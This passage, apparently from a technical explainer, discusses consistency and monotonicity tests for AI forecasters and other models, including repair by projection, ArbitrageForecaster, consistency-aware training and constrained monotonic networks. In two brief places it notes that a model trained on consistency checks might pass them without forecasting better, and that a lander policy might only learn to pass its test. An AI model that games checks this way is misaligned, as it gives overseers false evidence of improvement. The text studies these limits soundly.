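The probabilities in each row must not fall from left to right. But the forecast for the end of 2031 can correctly drop from 41% to 34% after a year without the event, or rise to 100% if the event occurs.

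Logic does require the average change to be zero. In January 2027 the forecaster expects a 10% chance of a jump to 100% and a 90% chance of a drop to 34.4%. The average of these is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 34.4%, or about 41%, the current forecast. If the forecaster expected a higher average, the current forecast should already be higher. A sequence whose expected next change is always zero is called a martingale.

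The general rule follows from an identity that Paleka and colleagues use to check conditional forecasts:

P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B).

If B is news that may arrive tomorrow, and the forecaster will learn whether it arrived, the right-hand side is the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. This average must equal today's forecast.

A long run of falls therefore does not prove that a forecaster is irrational. Among 1,000 independent events like the one in the example, about 100 forecasts would rise by 59 points and about 900 would fall by 6.6 points, so the rises and falls would roughly balance. A tester who left out the events that had already happened would see only the falls and wrongly conclude that the forecaster was biased.

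*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues, who found that language models' predictions violated a martingale property under resampling. They reduced the violations by further training. A model could satisfy this property without being monotone across deadlines, and vice versa.

When a model can search the web, a reasonable update can look like an inconsistency. Suppose that on Monday it gives a 20% chance of war by 2030, on Wednesday a ceasefire collapses, and on Friday it gives a 30% chance of war by 2027. Both forecasts may be reasonable given the news available when they were made. To test whether forecasts are consistent across deadlines, the tester should give the model the same information for every question, for instance by turning off search or supplying a fixed set of documents. Andrews also advises giving the model a single role in each batch of questions,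 since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

### Passes that say little

Cho and colleagues had labelled data, so they could count how many wrong answers their tests missed. In about 27% of tests, the model's answer to the original input was wrong but the relation held. In another 10%, the answer was wrong and the relation failed. The tests therefore caught only about a quarter of the wrong answers. A model that gets an input wrong often gets the altered version wrong in the same way, so the relation can still hold.

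A model passes the check on a chain of deadlines if its probabilities never fall as the deadlines get later. The differences between them can then serve as the probabilities that the event first happens in each period between deadlines, so all the answers fit a single coherent view of the future. The same answers would therefore pass any other test of coherence. But as Andrews points out, a model's probabilities can be perfectly coherent and still be terrible.

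Flat answers pass most easily, as with the forecaster that always gives 50%, or the Nomos models that ignored whether someone was a repeat offender. To detect such passes, a tester can report how often the output changed as well as how often it changed in the wrong direction. Here are invented results for three loan models, each tested on 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in income:

| Model | Right direction | No change | Reversed | Violation rate | Reversals as a share of changes |
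|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 900 | 20 | 2% | 20% |
| B | 900 | 50 | 50 | 5% | 5.3% |
| C | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | – |

Model A has a lower violation rate than model B, but when its output changes, it is almost four times as likely as model B's to move in the wrong direction. Model C passes every test because its output never changes, as the last column shows.

A high share of unchanged outputs isn't necessarily a fault. A sound loan program may give the same decision for both incomes in most pairs and change it only near a cut-off. It also helps to report how much the output varies across all applicants. If model C approves everyone, its output is the same for every applicant, but if it approves half of them and its decisions never change with income, it is using other features. For numerical outputs, the tester can compare the typical change within a pair with the spread of repeated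 answers to the same question.

A loose tolerance can also hide a consistent fault. Under the frequentist metric of Paleka and colleagues, a nested pair passes even with 59% for the narrower event and 50% for the wider one. Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance of happening by the first of five deadlines, and 2 points less for each later deadline. All ten pairs are in the wrong order, but they all pass because the largest gap is only 8 points. Reporting the share of pairs reversed by any amount (here 100%) alongside the share reversed by more than the tolerance (here 0%) would reveal this.

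## Whether removing violations improves accuracy

Removing reversals doesn't always make a forecaster more accurate. A reversed pair of forecasts contains at least one error, but the check doesn't show which forecast is wrong, so a tester may make the pair consistent by changing the more accurate one.

### Consistent models tend to be more accurate

Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy across eight language models, with and without written reasoning. They left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. For each rule, they calculated the correlation between forecasters' average violations and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

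The table gives some results for the arbitrage metric. For comparison, the last row gives the correlation of Brier scores with error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models.

| Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
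| Upper and lower limits on P(A and B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Nested events | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| MMLU error rate | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Only one coefficient is above 0.9, but the two conditional rules were good guides to accuracy on both sets of questions. The rule for nested events was a weaker guide than the MMLU error rate, which doesn't measure consistency. One possible reason is that a forecaster can pass the nested-events rule by keeping its forecasts close to 50%, but can't pass the conditional rule that way.

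These coefficients are imprecise. Even if the twelve forecasters were unrelated, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.84 for the 0.51, and from about 0.73 to 0.98 for the 0.92. But three were sizes of the same Llama model, and some differed only in whether the prompt asked for written reasoning, so they provide less evidence than twelve unrelated forecasters would.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of forecasters was limited and that part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy may exist because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. In that case, consistency could help a tester choose between models, but making one model more consistent would not necessarily make it more accurate.

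### Repair by projection

The simplest repair is isotonic regression. It replaces the forecasts with the closest sequence in the required order, measured by the sum of squared changes. This is a projection onto the set of ordered sequences.

An algorithm called "pool adjacent violators" finds the sequence. For forecasts that must not fall, it works from left to right. When a forecast is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average. If that average is lower than the forecast before the pair, the algorithm averages all three, and it keeps adding earlier forecasts until the average is no lower than the forecast before the group.

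In the earlier example, the forecasts for five successive deadlines were 20%, 25%, 60%, 30% and 35%. The algorithm first replaces the 60% and the 30% with their average, 45%. The last forecast, 35%, is lower than 45%, so the algorithm averages all three original values and replaces each with about 41.7%. If the 60% was a mistake and the other four forecasts were right, the repair removes most of the error in the 60% but makes the 30% and 35% forecasts wrong.

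*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions about an election. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5 points. Winning by at least 5 implies winning by at least 1, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. Projection changes both to 45%. The table shows the squared errors for each possible result.

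| Result | Sum for both questions, before | Sum, after | First question only, before | First question only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins by 5 points or more | 0.610 | 0.605 | 0.3600 | 0.3025 |
| Wins by at least 1 point but less than 5 | 0.610 | 0.505 | 0.3600 | 0.3025 |
| Loses, or wins by less than 1 point | 0.410 | 0.405 | 0.1600 | 0.2025 |

The sum falls whatever the result. For a reversal of size r, it falls by r²/2 + r if only the wider event happens, and by r²/2 otherwise. Here r is 0.10, so the sum falls by 0.105 or 0.005.

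Longer sequences have a similar guarantee. If we code outcomes as 0 or 1, every possible set of outcomes is in the required order. The ordered sequences form a convex set, so replacing the forecasts with the nearest ordered sequence brings them closer to every sequence in the set, including the true outcomes. The summed squared error therefore falls by at least the sum of the squared changes to the forecasts.

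The gain is small when the reversals are small. Suppose a forecaster gives the narrower event a probability 2 percentage points higher than the wider one, and there is a 5% chance that only the wider event happens. Projection then reduces the expected squared error by 0.0002 + 0.001 = 0.0012, or 0.0006 per question. By comparison, the forecaster that Yuan and colleagues tried to improve had a Brier score of about 0.15.

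The guarantee also applies only to the sum of the squared errors. If the candidate loses, the squared error on the first question rises from 0.16 to 0.2025. On average, the repair improves the forecast for the first question only if the true probability is above 42.5%, halfway between the old forecast and the new one. A user who asked the second question only to check the first may therefore get a worse answer about whether the candidate will win by at least 1 point.

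Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with two possible sets of true probabilities. If they are 50% and 40%, projection improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and projection makes it wrong.

A tester who has reason to trust one forecast more can use a weighted average. Suppose repeated answers to the first question have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and repeated answers to the second have a standard deviation of 15. Weighting each forecast by the inverse of its variance gives the first nine times as much weight, so both become 41%. These weights account only for random variation, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would receive a high weight.

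### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues built a similar repair into a forecasting program called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, the program writes one or more related questions, such as the negation, and asks an ordinary language model to forecast both the original and the related questions. It then treats the forecasts as market prices, calculates how a trader exploiting their inconsistency would move them, and returns the adjusted forecast for the original question. The program can also apply this procedure to its own output, which Paleka and colleagues did up to four times.

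The resulting forecasts can still be inconsistent with each other, because the program may pair each question with a different one. Paleka and colleagues give an example with three versions of the same question, and the same thing could happen with deadlines. Suppose the underlying model gives an event a 60% chance by 2027, 50% by 2030 and 30% by 2033. If the program pairs each deadline with the next, it changes the 2027 forecast to about 55% and the 2030 forecast to about 40%, which are still in the wrong order.

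The experiments used GPT-4o-mini and three rules: negation, paraphrase, and the rule that today's forecast must equal the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts. The program became more consistent on the rules it used for the repair, especially negation, and repeating the repair helped further. Neither its consistency on other rules nor the accuracy of its forecasts reliably improved.

Paleka and colleagues describe these runs as preliminary. Cost limited how many versions they could try, because each round multiplies the number of forecasts. With pairs of questions, four rounds take 2⁴ = 16 forecasts from the underlying model for every answer. They never used the rule for nested events, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether repairing monotonicity helps. It does show that a forecaster can improve on a consistency check without becoming more accurate, so they warn that a model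 trained to be consistent might pass the checks without forecasting any better.

### Training for accuracy

Conversely, training for accuracy can make forecasts more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles dated June 2023 to April 2025. Most of the answers were names of people or places, and the model gave an answer and the probability that it was correct. The training also included about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

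The training used reinforcement learning. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and how well the stated probability matched the outcome, but not on consistency.

After training, the model scored better on Chandak and colleagues' version of the Brier score than an open model about 15 times its size. They then tested the model on Paleka and colleagues' questions about events up to 2028. The table shows how the average violation changed.

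| Rule | Arbitrage metric | Frequentist metric |
|---|---|---|
| Nested events | −67% | −39% |
| Limits on P(A and B) | −75% | −42% |
| Paraphrase | −33% | −17% |
| Negation | +46% | +37% |
| All ten rules combined | −15% | −4% |

The paper's main text reports overall improvements of 44% and 19%, but the detailed results in the appendix show 15% and 4%, which match the averages across the ten rules.

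Violations for nested events were already small, and training reduced their average on the arbitrage metric from 0.010 to 0.003. The comparison covers one model before and after training, so chance may account for part of the change in violations of any single rule.

The model became less consistent on negation even though it became more accurate, so greater accuracy doesn't improve every kind of consistency. A general drop in the model's probabilities could produce this pattern, because the probabilities of an event and its negation would then add up to less than 100%, while nested events could stay in the right order. The published averages don't show whether this happened.

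### Reconciling forecasts with the reasoning behind them

Yuan and colleagues, from MIT and the investment firm Bridgewater, tried to improve consistency and accuracy together. They thought the reasoning behind two conflicting forecasts might help show which one is wrong. In the election example, one forecast might rest on how the candidate's party is managing its coalition and the other on polls. A model that reads both explanations has more evidence than either forecast used.

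The method has three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes related questions for each target question: its negation, a nested chain and, where possible, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. The average group has about seven questions, including the target.
2. GPT-5.1 searches the web and forecasts each question separately, with a short explanation.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions, forecasts and explanations in the group and revises each forecast.

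The researchers trained the smaller model on past questions with known outcomes. The training minimised a roughly equal mixture of three quantities: the Brier score on the target questions, the size of any inconsistencies, and the distance from the original forecasts. They then tested it on 1,587 ForecastBench target questions published between May and July 2026. Another model screened the related questions, and a manual review of 150 groups it had approved found no faulty relationships.

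On average over three training runs, the method reduced monotonicity violations by 82.5% and the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. The table compares it with simpler methods and with versions that lack one component. Lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Brier score | Monotonicity violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −37.4% |
| Full method | −9.3% | −82.5% |
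| Trained on ten runs of the same question, without related questions | −8.9% | −49.8% |
| Plain average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −53.5% |
| GPT-5.1 instead of the trained model | −5.8% | −2.2% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| Trained without the explanations | −2.7% | −79.4% |
| Pulling forecasts towards the group average | −0.9% | −23.7% |
| Pushing forecasts away from 50% | +1.7% | +5.3% |
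| GPT-5.1 told to satisfy every rule | +4.0% | −100% |

The full method greatly improved accuracy and removed many violations, but removing violations doesn't seem to have caused the gain in accuracy. Training without the penalty for inconsistency made the model just as accurate but removed less than half as many violations. Training without the explanations removed nearly as many violations as the full method but lost most of the gain in accuracy, so the explanations mattered much more for accuracy than the penalty did.

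The two rows for GPT-5.1 show the same pattern. When the model read the explanations and revised the forecasts, they became 5.8% more accurate, but the number and size of the reversals hardly changed. When it saw only the questions and the original forecasts and was told to satisfy every rule, it removed all the violations but made the forecasts 4% less accurate than the originals.

Averaging ten runs is a strong alternative because it reduces random variation, which causes both errors and reversals. The full method's advantage over averaging is statistically significant for consistency but not for accuracy (9.3% against 6.6%, p = 0.21). The significance tests treat the target questions as independent, but some were the same question with different dates, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

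Projection improved forecasts on the target questions by 2.8%, so it can help on average even though it isn't guaranteed to help on every question. But it enforced the rules for negations and sets of alternatives as well as for nested events, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from restoring monotonicity.

Andrews proposes adding a penalty for incoherent probabilities to a model's training, equal to the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar of total stakes. For a reversed nested pair, the penalty is half the size of the reversal. It pushes the higher forecast down and the lower one up equally, so, like projection, it doesn't take into account which forecast is wrong. Andrews presents such penalties as an addition to other training signals. Results from Yuan and colleagues support this, since their own inconsistency penalty made forecasts more consistent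 without measurably affecting accuracy.

### Models that can't violate the order

Another option is to build a model that can't produce a reversal. For neural networks, the oldest method is to allow no negative weights. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a fixed function called an activation. With no negative weights, raising an input can't lower any of the sums. If the activation never decreases as its input rises, the layer's outputs can't fall either, and the same holds for each later layer through to the final output. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses the same argument for networks that also take maximums and minimums, which can't fall when their inputs rise.

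The designer reverses the sign of a feature to make the output fall when that feature rises. Features with no required direction, such as the purpose of a loan, can have weights of either sign in the first layer. Their values are the same in both inputs of a monotonicity check, so they can't put the outputs in the wrong order. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes a method of this kind.

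The restriction on weights can prevent a network from learning the right function. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, explain that a network with ReLU activations and no negative weights can only produce a convex function, whose slope never decreases as the input grows. A bank couldn't use such a network to model a chance of repayment that rises quickly at low incomes and then levels off.

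Older designs avoided this with activations that level off at both ends, but these can make training slow, and the network's output is bounded, so it can't follow a trend far beyond the training data. Sartor and colleagues showed that a designer can instead alternate ReLU with its mirror image, which replaces positive values with zero. Combining the two gives

max(0, 1 + min(0, ax − 0.5)),

which is 0 for low x, rises in a straight line, and stays at 1 for high x if a is positive. With three hidden layers of alternating activations, a network without negative weights can match any non-decreasing function at any finite set of points.

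Some medical models use this approach for a chain of deadlines. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes a network that predicts the probability of an event, such as death, by time t. The network squares its weights so that none is negative, which keeps the predicted probability from falling as t increases. A language model receives a deadline as text, so a designer can't impose the same constraint on a single numerical input. But a user can ask for the chance that the event happens in each year, given that it hasn't happened earlier. If the answers for two successive years are 10% and 20%, the cumulative probabilities are 10% and 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. Cumulative probabilities calculated this way can't fall, but they are only as accurate as the yearly answers.

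Constrained tree boosting applies the idea to models such as LightGBM and XGBoost. While building a tree, the software rejects any split on income that would give people with higher incomes a lower score. It also limits the scores further down each branch so that later splits can't undo the order. The finished model is still worth testing, as the LightGBM results showed.

If the true relation is monotone, projecting a model's predictions onto the set of monotone functions brings them closer to the true function on average, because that function belongs to the set. This suggests that a monotonicity constraint should help. But training under a constraint differs from projecting a finished model, and it can produce a worse fit. The relation in the data may also not be monotone, as with the hospital patients whose symptom led to better treatment.

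In credit scoring, enforcing monotonicity usually reduces measured accuracy slightly. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) compared boosted trees with and without monotonicity constraints on several datasets of loans and bankruptcies. One measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid.

| Data | Loss in AUC | Loss in Brier score |
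|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.6–0.9% | 2.6–3.2% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Taiwanese credit | 1.1% | – |
| German credit | 0.3% | – |
| Largest datasets | 0.1–0.2% | – |

On average, the constraints made the predicted probabilities less accurate but affected the ranking of borrowers less. A lender that only needs to rank applicants would therefore lose little, while one that sets interest rates from the probabilities might lose more. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared on the largest datasets, but the loss on the Polish bankruptcy data is a reason for designers to measure it before accepting the constraint.

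*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) reports a similarly small effect for neural networks. The experiments compared networks whose weights had restricted signs with unrestricted networks. The mean R², the share of variation a model explains, differed by at most 0.011.

The constraints also make a network much easier to analyse. If an output rises with every input, it is highest when every input is at the top of its range and lowest when every input is at the bottom, so two evaluations give exact limits. The sign-constrained networks in these experiments were more general, but computing limits on their outputs was still 32 times faster than with one standard method and 20,600 times faster than with another.

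A designer who doesn't want to restrict the weights can add a penalty to the training loss for every training point where the output moves in the wrong direction. Sartor and colleagues call this "soft" monotonicity, because the network may still violate the order away from the training data. To rule that out, the designer has to certify the trained network with a solver. If the solver finds a counterexample, the designer can increase the penalty, retrain and check again. This method restricts the network less than banning negative weights does, but the solver can take too long on large networks.

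According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, certifying monotonicity is exactly as hard as certifying robustness, so the same solvers can do both. Certifying monotonicity is harder for networks with smooth, S-shaped activations, which is why existing checkers either accept only networks made of straight-line pieces, such as ReLU networks, or sometimes fail to reach an answer.

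### Retraining the moon lander

In the simulated moon landing, a violation shows which of the two results is wrong, which a reversed pair of forecasts doesn't. If the policy lands from the harder start but crashes from the easier one, the crash is what needs correcting, and the easier start is a good one to use for further training.

Christakis and colleagues used violations to choose starting positions during training. Ordinary training starts each game from a random position. Their "guided" version paused at regular intervals to test the policy, then began some later games from the starting positions that had produced violations. It used these positions more often as training went on, favoring recent failures. They trained ten policies with each method and compared them in pairs.

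The comparison used the version of the policy with the fewest bugs from each training run. Guided training produced fewer bugs in eight of the ten pairs and the same number in the other two. The average number of bugs fell from 16.7 to 10.9. This result alone could mean that the policy had only learned to pass the test, since the extra practice came from the same kind of test.

The game's reward is a more independent measure, because it depends on how well the craft lands rather than on comparisons between starts. When Christakis and colleagues chose the version with the highest reward from each run, guided training did better in nine of the ten pairs, with an average reward of 229 against 207. If neither method were better, guided training would do better in at least nine of ten pairs about 1% of the time.

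The experiment doesn't show that the violations were necessary. Failing positions may be more varied or more difficult than the usual random starts, and practising from other unusual positions might have helped as much. A third group of policies, trained from equally unusual positions that had produced no violations, would have distinguished between the two explanations. Christakis and colleagues describe the experiment as a feasibility study and leave a fuller investigation to later work.
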